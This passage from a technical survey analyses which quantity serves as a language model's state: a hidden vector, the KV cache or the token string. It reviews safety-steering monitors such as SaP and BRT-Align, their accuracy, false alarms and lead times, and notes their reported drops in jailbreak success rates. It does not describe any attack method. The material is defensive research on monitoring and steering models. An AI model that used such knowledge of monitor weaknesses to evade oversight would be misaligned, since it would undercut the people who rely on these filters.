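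In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write it the same way and account for how an edit at one position changes the text from which the model computes all later vectors. In both methods, the edit is made to the vector, while the token string functions as the state.

### SaP: a polytope of safe vectors

Chen and colleagues' method, SaP (Safety Polytope), formally describes generation as a constrained Markov decision process. In such a process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and certain expected costs must stay below limits. Here the state is the whole token string, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the string.

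SaP itself works with something much smaller, the vector $h$ at one layer and the last token. A one-layer network turns $h$ into a list of features $g(h)$, and the safe set consists of the vectors that satisfy $K$ inequalities,

$$\phi_k^\top g(h) \le \xi_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Each inequality defines a flat boundary in the feature space, and the region inside all of them is a polytope. The weights $\phi_k$ and thresholds $\xi_k$ are learned from texts that each have a single label, safe or unsafe. Training pushes safe examples inside every boundary by some margin and pushes each unsafe example across at least one. Most of the benefit came from the first 20 to 30 boundaries.

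At each token, SaP runs the model up to the chosen layer and checks whether the resulting vector satisfies the inequalities. If it violates any, SaP searches for the nearest vector inside the polytope, replaces the original with it, and runs the remaining layers. The search uses only a few steps of an approximate solver, so the replacement may still lie outside the polytope.

The theory behind SaP concerns costs summed over a whole text and shows that a polytope can approximate the set of safe policies. Chen and colleagues apply the polytope to single vectors because language models tend to represent concepts as directions in activation space. The analogy is reasonable, but they do not derive the single-vector version from the theory. SaP has no equation for how $h$ changes from one token to the next, so projecting a vector into the polytope gives no information about where the next vector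 will be.

SaP lowered the average success rate of nine kinds of attack that try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7b, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B, with almost no change in MMLU scores. However, under many attacks the steered text was incoherent, particularly on Ministral-8B.

Chen and colleagues also steered with an ordinary neural-network classifier in place of the polytope. On Llama2-7b, the classifier detected more accurately than the polytope (97.3% against 91.2%) but was less effective as a defense, so good detection does not ensure good control, even with the same vector. Tran and colleagues later replaced the polytope's flat boundaries with curved ones, which they used as barrier functions.

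### Reachability analysis

SaP acts when the current vector is already on the wrong side of a boundary. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, provides a way to act sooner. A system can be safe now but already certain to fail, like a car too close to a wall to stop. The states from which no controller action can prevent failure form the backward reachable tube of the failure set.

To compute the tube, one needs a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in the failure set, and a value function that satisfies

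$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that will occur if the controller chooses the best actions $a$ from now on. If $V(s)$ is negative, the system is in the tube. From any state with $V \ge 0$, some action leads to another state with $V \ge 0$, so the states outside the tube form a controlled invariant set.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, applied this to learned vectors. In one task, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. No one has usable equations for that, so they trained a world model consisting of an encoder that turns camera images into a vector $z$ and a network that predicts the next $z$ from the current one and the robot's action. They then trained a classifier to recognize spills from $z$ and computed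 $V$ on the world model's predictions. They caution that the resulting assurance holds only in the robot's "representation of the world".

Training at least pushes their $z$ toward being a state, because the world model has to predict the next $z$ from the present one and does badly if $z$ lacks something the prediction needs. A transformer's training puts no such pressure on the vector at a middle layer, which can omit anything that later tokens can retrieve from the cache.

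### BRT-Align step by step

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied the method to language models under the name BRT-Align. They first consider the KV cache as the state and call this representation exact, but they set it aside because it grows with every token and is impractical for safety analysis.

In its place they put a "partially observable abstraction". The new state $z_t$ is the layer 20 vector of the last emitted token, and $z_0$ comes from the prompt. They also assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. The dynamics become

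$$z_{t+1} = \tilde f(z_t), \qquad \text{or with an edit,} \qquad z_{t+1} = \tilde f(z_t + u_t).$$

Greedy decoding removes the randomness, so the cache determines the next vector. The equation makes the stronger assumption that $z_t$ alone determines the next vector, which Karnik and Bansal do not test. They also call the system partially observable, which in control theory means that the available measurements don't reveal its whole state. This suggests that $z_t$ alone is not enough.

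Karnik and Bansal record the vectors from real responses, which the model computed with its full cache, and learn $V$ from them, so BRT-Align never needs to build $\tilde f$. They use the equation only to justify giving $V$ a single vector as input.

A separate classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, estimates the probability $c$ that the text so far is offensive. The margin is $\ell(z_t) = 0.5 - c(y_0,\dots,y_t)$, and failure means $\ell \le 0$. Despite the notation, the margin is computed from the whole token string, not from $z_t$.

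**The value function.** Karnik and Bansal define $V(z_t)$ as the smallest margin from token $t$ to the last token $T$. They learn it with the recursion

$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\{\ell(z_t),\, V(z_{t+1})\}, \qquad V(z_T) = \ell(z_T),$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.99. They call this version RL-BRT-Align. A simpler one, Sample-BRT-Align, trains $V$ at every token to predict the margin of the finished text.

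Take a five-token response that turns offensive at the fourth token and that the classifier narrowly accepts once it is complete. With $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity, the training targets are:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin $\ell$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Target for RL-BRT-Align | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Target for Sample-BRT-Align | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

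The recursion carries the effect of the bad moment back to earlier tokens, so a perfectly trained RL-BRT-Align would raise the alarm at the first token, while Sample-BRT-Align would never raise it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the warning weakens slowly with distance from the bad moment. If the margin is 0.4 until it drops to −0.1, the target is negative for the 22 tokens before the drop and positive at earlier tokens.

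**The switching rule.** At each token, the filter computes $V(z_t)$ and applies

$$u_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(z_t) > \alpha,\\ \arg\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le R} V(z_t + \epsilon) & \text{if } V(z_t) \le \alpha. \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 0.3, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal call the filter least restrictive because it does not change safe text. But when it intervenes, it samples edits $\epsilon$ of length up to $R$ and keeps the one with the highest value, whereas a barrier filter chooses the smallest edit that suffices. The radius $R$ can be large. On Qwen2-1.5B and Falcon-7B, it exceeds the length of the longest layer 20 vector that Karnik and Bansal measured.

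The recursion for $V$ also omits the standard equation's maximum over actions, because Karnik and Bansal learn $V$ for the model without interventions. A negative value thus means that the unedited model is heading for offensive text, which steering may still prevent. Learning $V$ this way also means that the filter chooses each edit as if no more would follow, and that it relies on $V$ at edited vectors unlike any in the training data.

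### Warnings and steered text

Karnik and Bansal tested BRT-Align on five open models, with SaP and RE-Control retrained for the same task. As monitors on Llama2-7b, the methods classified these shares of completions correctly:

| Monitor | Unsafe completions | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| RL-BRT-Align | 98% | 75% |
| Sample-BRT-Align | 96% | 84% |

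SaP flags nearly everything and RE-Control flags nothing, so neither baseline is useful here. Their failure is probably due more to their training than to their choice of state, since all the monitors read layer 20, and RE-Control and Sample-BRT-Align both predict the margin of the finished text.

A 75% score on safe text still means many false alarms. On BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the training prompts, 14% of Llama2-7b's unedited test responses were offensive. If the monitor's rates hold there, 1,000 responses would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones. Some of the 215 may count as false only because Karnik and Bansal judge each monitor by the finished text. By that standard, an alarm about a response like the one in the five-token example would be a mistake.

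Karnik and Bansal report that RL-BRT-Align anticipates harmful completions by 7 to 10 tokens on average. Their results for individual models instead give the position of the first flagged token, which ranges from 7.4 on Falcon-7B to 12.3 on gpt-oss-20b. This position measures how early in the response the alarm came, but not how long before the offensive words, so a monitor that always flagged the first token would get the best score.

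The steering experiments used only prompts that drew an offensive response from the unedited model. The safety rate is the share of responses after steering that the classifier accepts. Coherence measures how similar in meaning the response is to the prompt.

| Model | Safety rate: SaP | RE-Control | RL-BRT-Align | Coherence: SaP | RE-Control | RL-BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
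| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

RL-BRT-Align is the safest on every model and the least coherent. It takes 0.9 seconds per response on Llama2-7b, compared with 1.7 for SaP and 5.8 for RE-Control. Over all prompts, including those that needed no correction, it raised Llama2-7b's safety rate from 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.94 for RE-Control.

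The same classifier supplied the training signal and graded the responses, so a response counts as safe if it merely avoids what that classifier recognizes. One published example asks the reader to imagine being in the shoes of a snowstorm, which is harmless but makes little sense as a continuation of the prompt.

### Useful vectors and true states

These results are good evidence that the vector is useful. A small network can often predict from one layer at one position that a response will turn out badly, and edits at that position often prevent it. This may be enough for an engineer who wants fewer offensive replies.

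Accuracy, lead time and safety rates do not test whether $z_t$ is a state. They are averages over many texts, and they can be high even if many histories with the same $z_t$ lead to different futures. They also concern a single yes-or-no fact about the future, while a state must determine the probabilities of everything the model may write. Steering success does not test this either, because the model keeps its full cache throughout and the filter takes a new reading at every token, so it can correct errors in its own predictions.

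An experiment in robotics shows the difference. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, trained a world model on camera images of a robot arm tilting an opaque bottle, which was either empty or full of rice. A simple classifier on the encoded images recognized spills with 99.4% accuracy. But when the arm was about to spill the rice, more than half the time the world model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20%. A full bottle and an empty one look the same until the rice comes out. With a touch sensor in the robot's finger, the model made this mistake only once.

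BRT-Align passes a harder test than that classifier because it predicts the outcome of the finished text, not just the present situation. Its errors could still come from information missing in $z_t$, imperfect training, or both, and we can't tell which from the scores. A direct test for missing information would compare texts with nearly the same $z_t$ but different beginnings, or check whether $V$ improves when it also receives the earlier tokens, but Karnik and Bansal report neither.

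A safety filter can work better with a vector that is less like a state, in that its training didn't require it to predict its own next value. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares a world model's vector, learned without safety labels, with a vector of 20 numbers that a separate encoder learned from safety labels alone. Almost every safe transition shared a cell with a hazardous one in the world model's vector space, compared with fewer than half in the 20-number space. When both filters were set to miss hazards at the same rate, the one using the 20 numbers refused about half as many safe actions.

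Reachability analysis can use a state other than a single token's vector. For AI agents that drive a simulated car or shop online, Pandya and colleagues define the latent state as an encoding of the recent history of observations and actions, which can be as long as the model's context window. Their value function also includes the maximum over actions, so they learn a fallback policy together with the value function. A negative value means that even the best available response will fail.

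## The key-value cache or the whole token string as the state

Karnik and Bansal called the KV cache an exact state and set it aside only because it grows with every token. The argument for using the cache is that a running language model keeps almost nothing else from one token to the next. After each token is processed, the software discards its queries, attention weights and residual-stream vectors but keeps its keys and values in memory. Earlier tokens can influence later computation only through these keys and values.

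### The proof that the cache is a state

Pakniyat turns this observation into a theorem. Let $X_n$ be the cache after $n$ tokens, $w$ the next token, and $z$ the logits that the model computes after reading $w$. Then there are fixed functions $\varphi$ and $\eta$ such that

$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w), \qquad z = \eta(X_n, w).$$

The equation on the left has the form required of a state, with the token as the input. The proof first shows that adding a token changes nothing at earlier positions, and then that the computation for the new token takes only keys and values from those positions.

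For the first part, we compare the model's computation on a text of $n$ tokens with its computation on the same text plus one token. The embedding vectors at the first $n$ positions are the same in both, because each depends only on its own token and position. Every later step except attention works on each position separately, so it preserves this agreement.

Attention is the only step where the new token could affect the vectors at earlier positions. Each position computes a score for every position it might attend to, so the new token gives each earlier position one more score. The mask sets that score to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. For example, a position with scores of 1 and 2 has weights of 0.27 and 0.73. Adding a score of minus infinity makes the weights 0.27, 0.73 and 0, which leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The vectors that enter the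 next layer are therefore the same as before at the first $n$ positions, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

The second part holds because attention at each layer combines the new token's key and value with the cached ones from that layer and uses nothing else from earlier positions. The last layer therefore produces the same vector for the new token, and hence the same logits, as a full run over the whole text. Appending the new keys and values to $X_n$ gives $X_{n+1}$.

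Both functions are deterministic. All the randomness is in the sampler, which draws the next $w$ from the softmax of $z$. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, describes the same system as a decision process, with the cache as the state and the sampled token as the action.

The cache alone does not directly give the probabilities of the next token, because the logits depend on $X_n$ and $w$ together and the cache does not store the last layer's output. To include the sampler, so that the system predicts the next token instead of receiving it as an input, the state must be either the cache of all tokens but the newest, plus the newest token itself, or the full cache plus the newest token's last-layer vector. RE-Control's formal state is of the second kind. The added item is tiny compared with the cache.

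The theorem covers texts that fit in the context window. Once the oldest tokens start to drop out, the cache that the software has kept can differ from one recomputed from the remaining tokens.

### A model that rewrites its cache

*Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) uses the same state equations, with the cache and the last-layer vector as the state. In an ordinary transformer, $\varphi$ only appends entries to the cache. The paper adds a second, smaller transformer, the Cache Processor, which changes existing entries.

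The Cache Processor runs whenever the model writes a newline, which marks the end of a reasoning step. It adds a learned correction to the keys and values of the step just finished and of the 32 earlier positions that step attended to most. It has no causal mask, so later tokens can affect the entry for an earlier one. Oomerjee and colleagues first fine-tune the language model on mathematics problems, then freeze it and train only the processor to make the next reasoning step easier to predict.

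They tested four small fine-tuned models on seven benchmarks, with and without the processor. Accuracy was higher with the processor in most cases. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 38.0% to 44.6% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and Llama 3.2 3B rose from 46.8% to 51.3% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The processor changed the cached values considerably but barely changed the keys, and most of the changes were in the earliest layers.

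Some of the gain may come from the processor's extra parameters and computation. When Oomerjee and colleagues compared models trained for the same number of passes over the data, the processor still helped on most benchmarks, but ordinary fine-tuning did better on the harder problems in the MATH benchmark.

The experiment shows that the cache causally acts as the model's memory, because rewriting the cache changes how the model continues the same text. The new cache still follows from the old one by a fixed rule, so the cache, together with some bookkeeping about the current step, remains a state of the combined system. The token string also remains a state because the processor is deterministic, but recomputing the correct cache from the string requires running the processor at the same newlines.

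### The token string as a Markov chain

The case for the token string is that the cache is a function of it. Given the string and the weights, one can run the model and obtain every key and value. The string is also readable, and it has the same form for every model that uses the same vocabulary. With $s_t$ for the string at step $t$, its dynamics are

$$s_{t+1} = \Pi_T(s_t \circ w_{t+1}),$$

where $\circ$ appends the sampled token and $\Pi_T$ keeps only the last $T$ tokens, which is how Pakniyat represents the context window. The probabilities of $w_{t+1}$ depend only on $s_t$. A process whose next value depends, apart from chance, only on its present value is a Markov chain, and this one is finite because there are only so many strings of up to $T$ tokens.

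Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) study this chain in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. Their smallest example has a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From the string 01, the chain can go only to 010 or 011. From 011, it drops the first digit and goes to either 110 or 111. Once the window is full it stays full, so the chain never returns to the six shorter strings.

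Zekri and colleagues prove that such a chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies that does not depend on the prompt. The reason is that the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so from any full window the model could, with enough luck, write any other. They also bound how quickly the chain forgets its prompt. After $n$ tokens with a window of $K$, its probabilities differ from the long-run frequencies by at most

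$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of going from one full window to another in exactly $K$ steps.

They trained a tiny transformer on the two-token example and varied the temperature, the number by which the sampler divides the logits before the softmax. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. The chain reached its long-run frequencies after 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and after 300 steps at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, it had not reached them after a million steps.

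For a real model, the bound has no practical use. GPT-2-small has about $10^{4814}$ possible full windows. The probabilities of reaching them in 1,024 steps add up to 1, so the smallest is at most $10^{-4814}$, and the bound stays close to 1 for any length of text that anyone could generate. The exactness of the chain is more useful than its long-run behavior. It gives a precise meaning to quantities such as the probability of ever writing a forbidden phrase, although nobody can write down the matrix needed to compute them.

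### Why greedy decoding must end in a cycle

Under greedy decoding, each string has exactly one successor. There are finitely many strings, so a model that never stops must eventually revisit one and then repeat the same cycle forever. Pakniyat proves this for any model with a bounded window, fixed weights and a fixed rule for breaking ties.

For example, Zekri and colleagues trained their tiny model on the rule that the next digit is 0 if the last three digits add up to an even number, and 1 otherwise. Starting from 001, the window becomes 011, 110, 100 and then 001 again. The other windows also lie on cycles, with 010 and 101 alternating and 000 and 111 each repeating.

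Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, get stuck in loops under greedy decoding, and Pakniyat attributes this directly to the theorem. But the theorem allows GPT-2-small to write about $10^{4814}$ tokens before the first repetition, so it can't account for loops that appear within one answer.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report measurements that point to a different cause. They gave several open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive words or tokens) occurred at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%. Both models have finite windows, so the theorem applies equally to both.

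In one case, the small model endlessly repeated the same fact about pairs of letters. Pipis and colleagues had the larger model continue the text from just before the final loop, again with greedy decoding, and it did not get stuck. The two models started from the same string and differed only in the rule that maps a string to its successor, so the loop came from what the small model had learned.

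One mechanism they propose can be shown with an example. Suppose that at some step the larger model makes progress with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. The small model has learned that some step forward is likely but can't distinguish the right one among five candidates. It spreads the 0.7 evenly, so each candidate gets 0.14, while restating keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement every time. Raising the temperature breaks such loops, but the small models' answers remain longer than the larger model's because the probabilities are still misplaced.

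### Whether the cache is minimal

Pakniyat also calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic" of the past. Here, a sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything about the past that affects the future, as any state does. It is minimal if it distinguishes between pasts only when the difference affects the future. The proof shows that the cache is sufficient but does not address whether it is minimal.

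Two histories belong to the same class if the model gives the same next-token probabilities whenever the same continuation is added to both. The minimal state records only the history's class. Every other valid state also determines the class, because two histories can't share a state value if some continuation leads to different predictions.

A model that writes 0s and 1s could have next-token probabilities that depend only on whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The $2^{1000}$ possible histories of 1,000 digits would then fall into two classes, so the minimal state would be a single bit. A transformer that followed this rule would still store keys and values for all 1,000 digits.

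In real models, the cache also takes up far more storage than the token string. GPT-2-small caches 18,432 numbers for each token, whereas the token's index in the vocabulary fits in 16 bits. At 16 bits per number, the cache for a full window of 1,024 tokens takes up about 38 megabytes. The model can recompute that cache from the token indices, which take up 2 kilobytes.

Whether a state is minimal depends on which histories it distinguishes, not on how efficiently it is stored. The first layer's key and value at each position depend only on the token and its position, so, barring coincidences, different texts produce different caches. The cache is therefore minimal only if every difference between two texts changes what the model may write later.

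In exact arithmetic, the key-value cache could well be a minimal state, since changing one early word probably shifts some later probability very slightly. But then the token string is just as minimal, so minimality gives no reason to prefer the cache. If we ignore differences in the tenth decimal place, many texts lead to the same later probabilities, and neither the cache nor the string is close to minimal.

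Oomerjee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through information theory. They prove that a model can predict text well only if its cache shares enough information with the text so far, and they argue that training therefore pushes the cache to keep details that are unnecessary for predicting later text. The theorem gives only a lower limit on the shared information, so it does not show that training causes the excess. Even before training, a transformer's first-layer keys and values would normally identify every token.

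Their benchmark results are more persuasive. The models reasoned better with a rewritten cache, even though it can't contain more information about the text than the original did. This suggests that the original held the information in an unhelpful form or along with distracting detail, although the processor's additional computation could also explain part of the improvement.

### The claim that the cache is redundant

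Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cache is not a separate state. Each layer computes a token's key and value by normalizing that token's residual-stream vector and multiplying it by fixed matrices. Most current models also rotate the key by an angle that depends on the token's position. These steps are deterministic, so the cache contains no information that the residual stream lacks.

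They tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In one test, they recomputed the keys and values from the residual-stream vectors that entered each layer and compared them with the cached ones. The difference was exactly zero in every layer with ordinary attention. In another, they generated 30 tokens with greedy decoding, once with the cache and once by rerunning the model on the whole text for every token. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

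Larger tests show that this agreement depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three models on school mathematics problems with and without the cache, using 16-bit numbers. The two texts differed somewhere in all 31,500 pairs of runs. With 32-bit numbers, none of the tokens they compared changed. They attribute the differences to rounding errors, which vary because the two procedures add the same numbers in different orders.

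The size of the effect is unclear. The average disagreement between the two sets of predictions is about a hundred times larger in the main experiment than in the comparison with 32-bit arithmetic, perhaps because the main experiment includes many steps after the texts had diverged. In any case, a string determines the cache exactly only if the order of operations is also fixed, and the running model uses the numbers actually in the cache.

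Qasim and colleagues also propose a method, KV-Direct, that stores one residual-stream vector per token and recomputes old keys and values as needed. For Gemma 3-4B, KV-Direct uses 5 kilobytes per token, compared with 136 for the key-value cache. Over a 20-turn conversation, peak memory stayed at 42 megabytes with KV-Direct but grew to 103 with the ordinary cache.

### What one layer's vectors determine

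The phrase "one vector per token" doesn't specify which layer the vector comes from. Qasim and colleagues prove that the residual-stream vectors of all tokens at any one layer determine the probabilities of the next token. The proof is simply to run the remaining layers on those vectors. But a state must also determine what happens after the next token arrives, which the proof does not cover.

Suppose the state contains only the vectors that enter layer 7 of GPT-2-small, for every token in the text. Running layers 7 to 12 on these vectors gives the right probabilities for the next token. But the sampled token has to start at layer 1, and in each of layers 1 to 6 its query must be compared with the keys of all earlier tokens. The model computed those keys from the inputs to layers 1 to 6, which were not stored, and a transformer has no procedure for running its layers backward to recover them.

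The layer 7 vectors may still be a state. If different texts always produce different vectors at that layer, one could in principle recover the text from them and recompute everything else. But that would require a separate argument and a practical way to invert the vectors. The embedding needs neither, because all the other layers are computed from it.

None of the experiments fills this gap. The reconstruction test computes each layer's keys and values from that layer's own vectors, so it uses one vector per layer for each token. In another test, Qasim and colleagues ran one prompt about the capital of Australia and another about the language spoken in France. At each layer in turn, they replaced the residual stream of the French prompt with that of the Australian one and let the forward pass continue. The model answered "Canberra" every time, with exactly the same probabilities as for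 the Australian prompt. This confirms that the vectors at one layer determine the current output, but the test ends before any new token has to attend to keys from the layers below the replacement.

The same difficulty affects the memory and speed figures for KV-Direct. The 5-kilobyte memory figure assumes one stored vector per token for the whole network. The speed figures assume that a single normalization and multiplication can recover the keys and values at any layer. If the stored vector is the embedding, recovering the keys and values at layer 20 requires running the 19 layers below it on the entire preceding text.

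*AnchorKV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, makes this explicit. The method stores the residual-stream vectors of all tokens at a few chosen layers, always including the embedding when the full cache must be restored, and runs the model's own layers to compute the rest. This restored the cache exactly on 12 models. A control that used a stored vector directly for the layers above it, without running the layers in between, gave wrong keys and values in all 34 cases where it applied.

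Li and colleagues also found that storing every layer's vectors usually takes more memory than storing the cache. In many recent models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache but not the residual stream.

| Model | KV cache per token | Residual stream at all layers | Embedding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 112 KB | 56 KB | 2 KB |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12 KB | 42 KB | 1.8 KB |
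| Gemma 3-4B | 136 KB | 170 KB | 5 KB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 KB | 256 KB | 8 KB |

The last column shows the large savings, but in these models the software looks up each embedding from the token's index. Storing the index serves the same purpose and takes two or three bytes. Taken to its conclusion, the argument that the cache is redundant therefore makes the token string the compact state and the residual stream an intermediate result.

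Gemma 3-4B also shows how easy it is to leave something out of the state. In 29 of its 34 layers, each token attends only to a limited stretch of recent text, and the rotation of the keys depends on the position within that stretch, which the residual-stream vector does not contain. When Qasim and colleagues ran the model without its cache, its accuracy on a test of common-sense sentence completion fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the same as guessing. Li and colleagues also stored the position, which takes four bytes per token, and recovered the keys exactly.

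This is consistent with the proof that the cache is a state, since a system can have several valid states. "Redundant" means that someone with the token string and enough computing time does not need the cache.

### Layers, tokens and tool calls as separate clocks

In the cache equations, one step of the token clock, from $X_n$ to $X_{n+1}$, contains a complete pass through the layers. During that pass, the cached entries for earlier tokens are the frozen context of the layer-by-layer controllers. Given the cache, the residual stream is therefore a valid state within one pass, and the cache connects that pass to the next.

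According to Pakniyat, control papers distort this structure in other ways besides conflating the two clocks. An influential analysis of prompting, for instance, collapses the whole network into one operator and introduces the control input as an added token in one place and as a change to the initial text in another. An added token arrives while the process is running and takes up a time step, whereas a changed prompt alters where the process starts. By contrast, papers that treat depth as continuous time often follow the layers closely but keep only attention, leaving out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters outside the embeddings.

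He also points out that an exact state does not provide a measure of whether the text is correct. Distances between strings or their embeddings do not generally provide one either. He therefore adds an evaluator that checks each claim as the model completes it, and counts claims separately from tokens. If every new claim has at least a 2% chance of being wrong when all earlier ones were right, the chance that the first 100 are all right is at most $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. The 2% is an assumption about a particular model and task, and the architecture does not imply it.

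Tool calls add another clock. Many models now work as agents that search the web, run programs or control machines, and Pakniyat models them as a hybrid system, which combines ordinary step-by-step dynamics with switches between modes. In the generation mode, the string grows by one token at a time. When it reaches a set of strings that the designer has marked as tool calls, generation pauses and the system enters the external mode. The tool runs, and its output $y$ comes back as text:

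$$s^+ = \Pi_T\big(\Phi(s, \text{enc}(y))\big).$$

Here $\text{enc}(y)$ is the output converted to tokens, and $\Phi$ inserts it into the context. One insertion can add thousands of tokens, pushing an equal number out of a full window. Layers run at hardware speed and tokens come at a nearly regular pace, but tool calls come at irregular times that depend on what the model writes.

When an agent uses tools, neither the string nor the cache is the agent's full state. If an agent checks a bank balance in two runs with identical text so far, and the account is empty in one run and full in the other, the texts will differ from then on. A designer can either treat the tool's output as an external input, in which case the string still determines everything else, or add the account to the state. Pakniyat's equations allow both, since the tool's output depends on a separate variable for the environment.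 He leaves the detailed analysis of the hybrid system to later work.

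## Whether each candidate determines what the model does next

Pakniyat proves that the KV cache and the next token together determine what follows. Within one forward pass, the last token's residual stream is also a state as long as the cache stays fixed. It is less clear whether a single hidden vector is enough to determine what follows from one token to the next, or whether the token string is still enough once a filter edits activations.

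### A model small enough to check by hand

One example is a one-layer model with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, represented by the numbers 1, −1 and 0. It has no MLP and no positional information, and its attention weights all tokens equally. The hidden state $h$ is the newest token's number plus the mean of the numbers for all tokens so far.

| Text | Newest token | Mean of all tokens | $h$ |
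|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a b c a | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| c a | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

$h$ is 0 after both "a b c" and "c", but appending "a" makes it 1.25 in one case and 1.5 in the other. The same value and input can lead to different next values, so $h$ is not a state. BRT-Align assumes that each vector determines the next one, which would be false for this model.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) applies a similar test to next-token prediction. If two texts share a representation but have different next-token probabilities, no predictor that uses only the representation can be right about both. That test would not detect the problem here, because the small model computes its next-token probabilities from $h$. They are therefore the same after "a b c" and after "c", and the difference appears one token later.

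The cache tells the two texts apart, since it holds 1, −1 and 0 in one case and a single 0 in the other. A smaller state also works, namely the sum $S$ of the tokens and their count $n$. When token $x$ arrives,

$$S' = S + x, \qquad n' = n + 1, \qquad h' = x + S'/n'.$$

The pair is (0, 3) after "a b c" and (0, 1) after "c". It always has two numbers, while the cache grows with the length of the text.

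State-space language models are designed so that their memory $m$, which has a fixed size, is a state. *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (2026) writes the update as $m' = \alpha(x)\,m + \beta(x)$, applied to each number in the memory separately. The sum and count follow this rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = (x, 1)$. In a transformer, the attention weights depend on the query, so the model can't reuse one query's sum for another and keeps all the keys and values instead.

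### The injectivity theorem

"a b c" and "c" give the same $h$ only because of the numbers chosen for the tokens. If a were 1.01 instead of 1, $h$ would be 0.0033 after "a b c" and still 0 after "c". *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a transformer with typical weights, no two texts share a last-token vector. If so, the vector identifies the text, which determines everything else the model computes.

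The theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals its Taylor series. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU qualify. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, different texts have different last-token vectors at the final layer with probability one.

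The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance $D(\theta)$ between their vectors as a function of the weights $\theta$. This function is real-analytic because the network is built from real-analytic parts. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. In two dimensions, such a set could be a curve, which a randomly chosen point has probability zero of hitting.

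One setting of the weights that makes the two vectors differ is therefore enough. If the texts differ in their last token or their length, switching off the layers reduces the vector to the last token's embedding plus its position vector. If they differ only earlier, an attention head at the last position can be made to attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the set of weights that make any pair collide still has measure zero.

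Training has zero probability of moving the weights onto this set, and so of causing a collision, in any finite number of steps. Each gradient step is a real-analytic map of the weights, which can stretch or fold a region but does not flatten it into a set of measure zero.

In the toy model, the texts "c" and "c c" both make $h$ equal to twice the value of c, whatever that value is, so only position information can separate them. Nikolaou and colleagues also point out that someone could build collisions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

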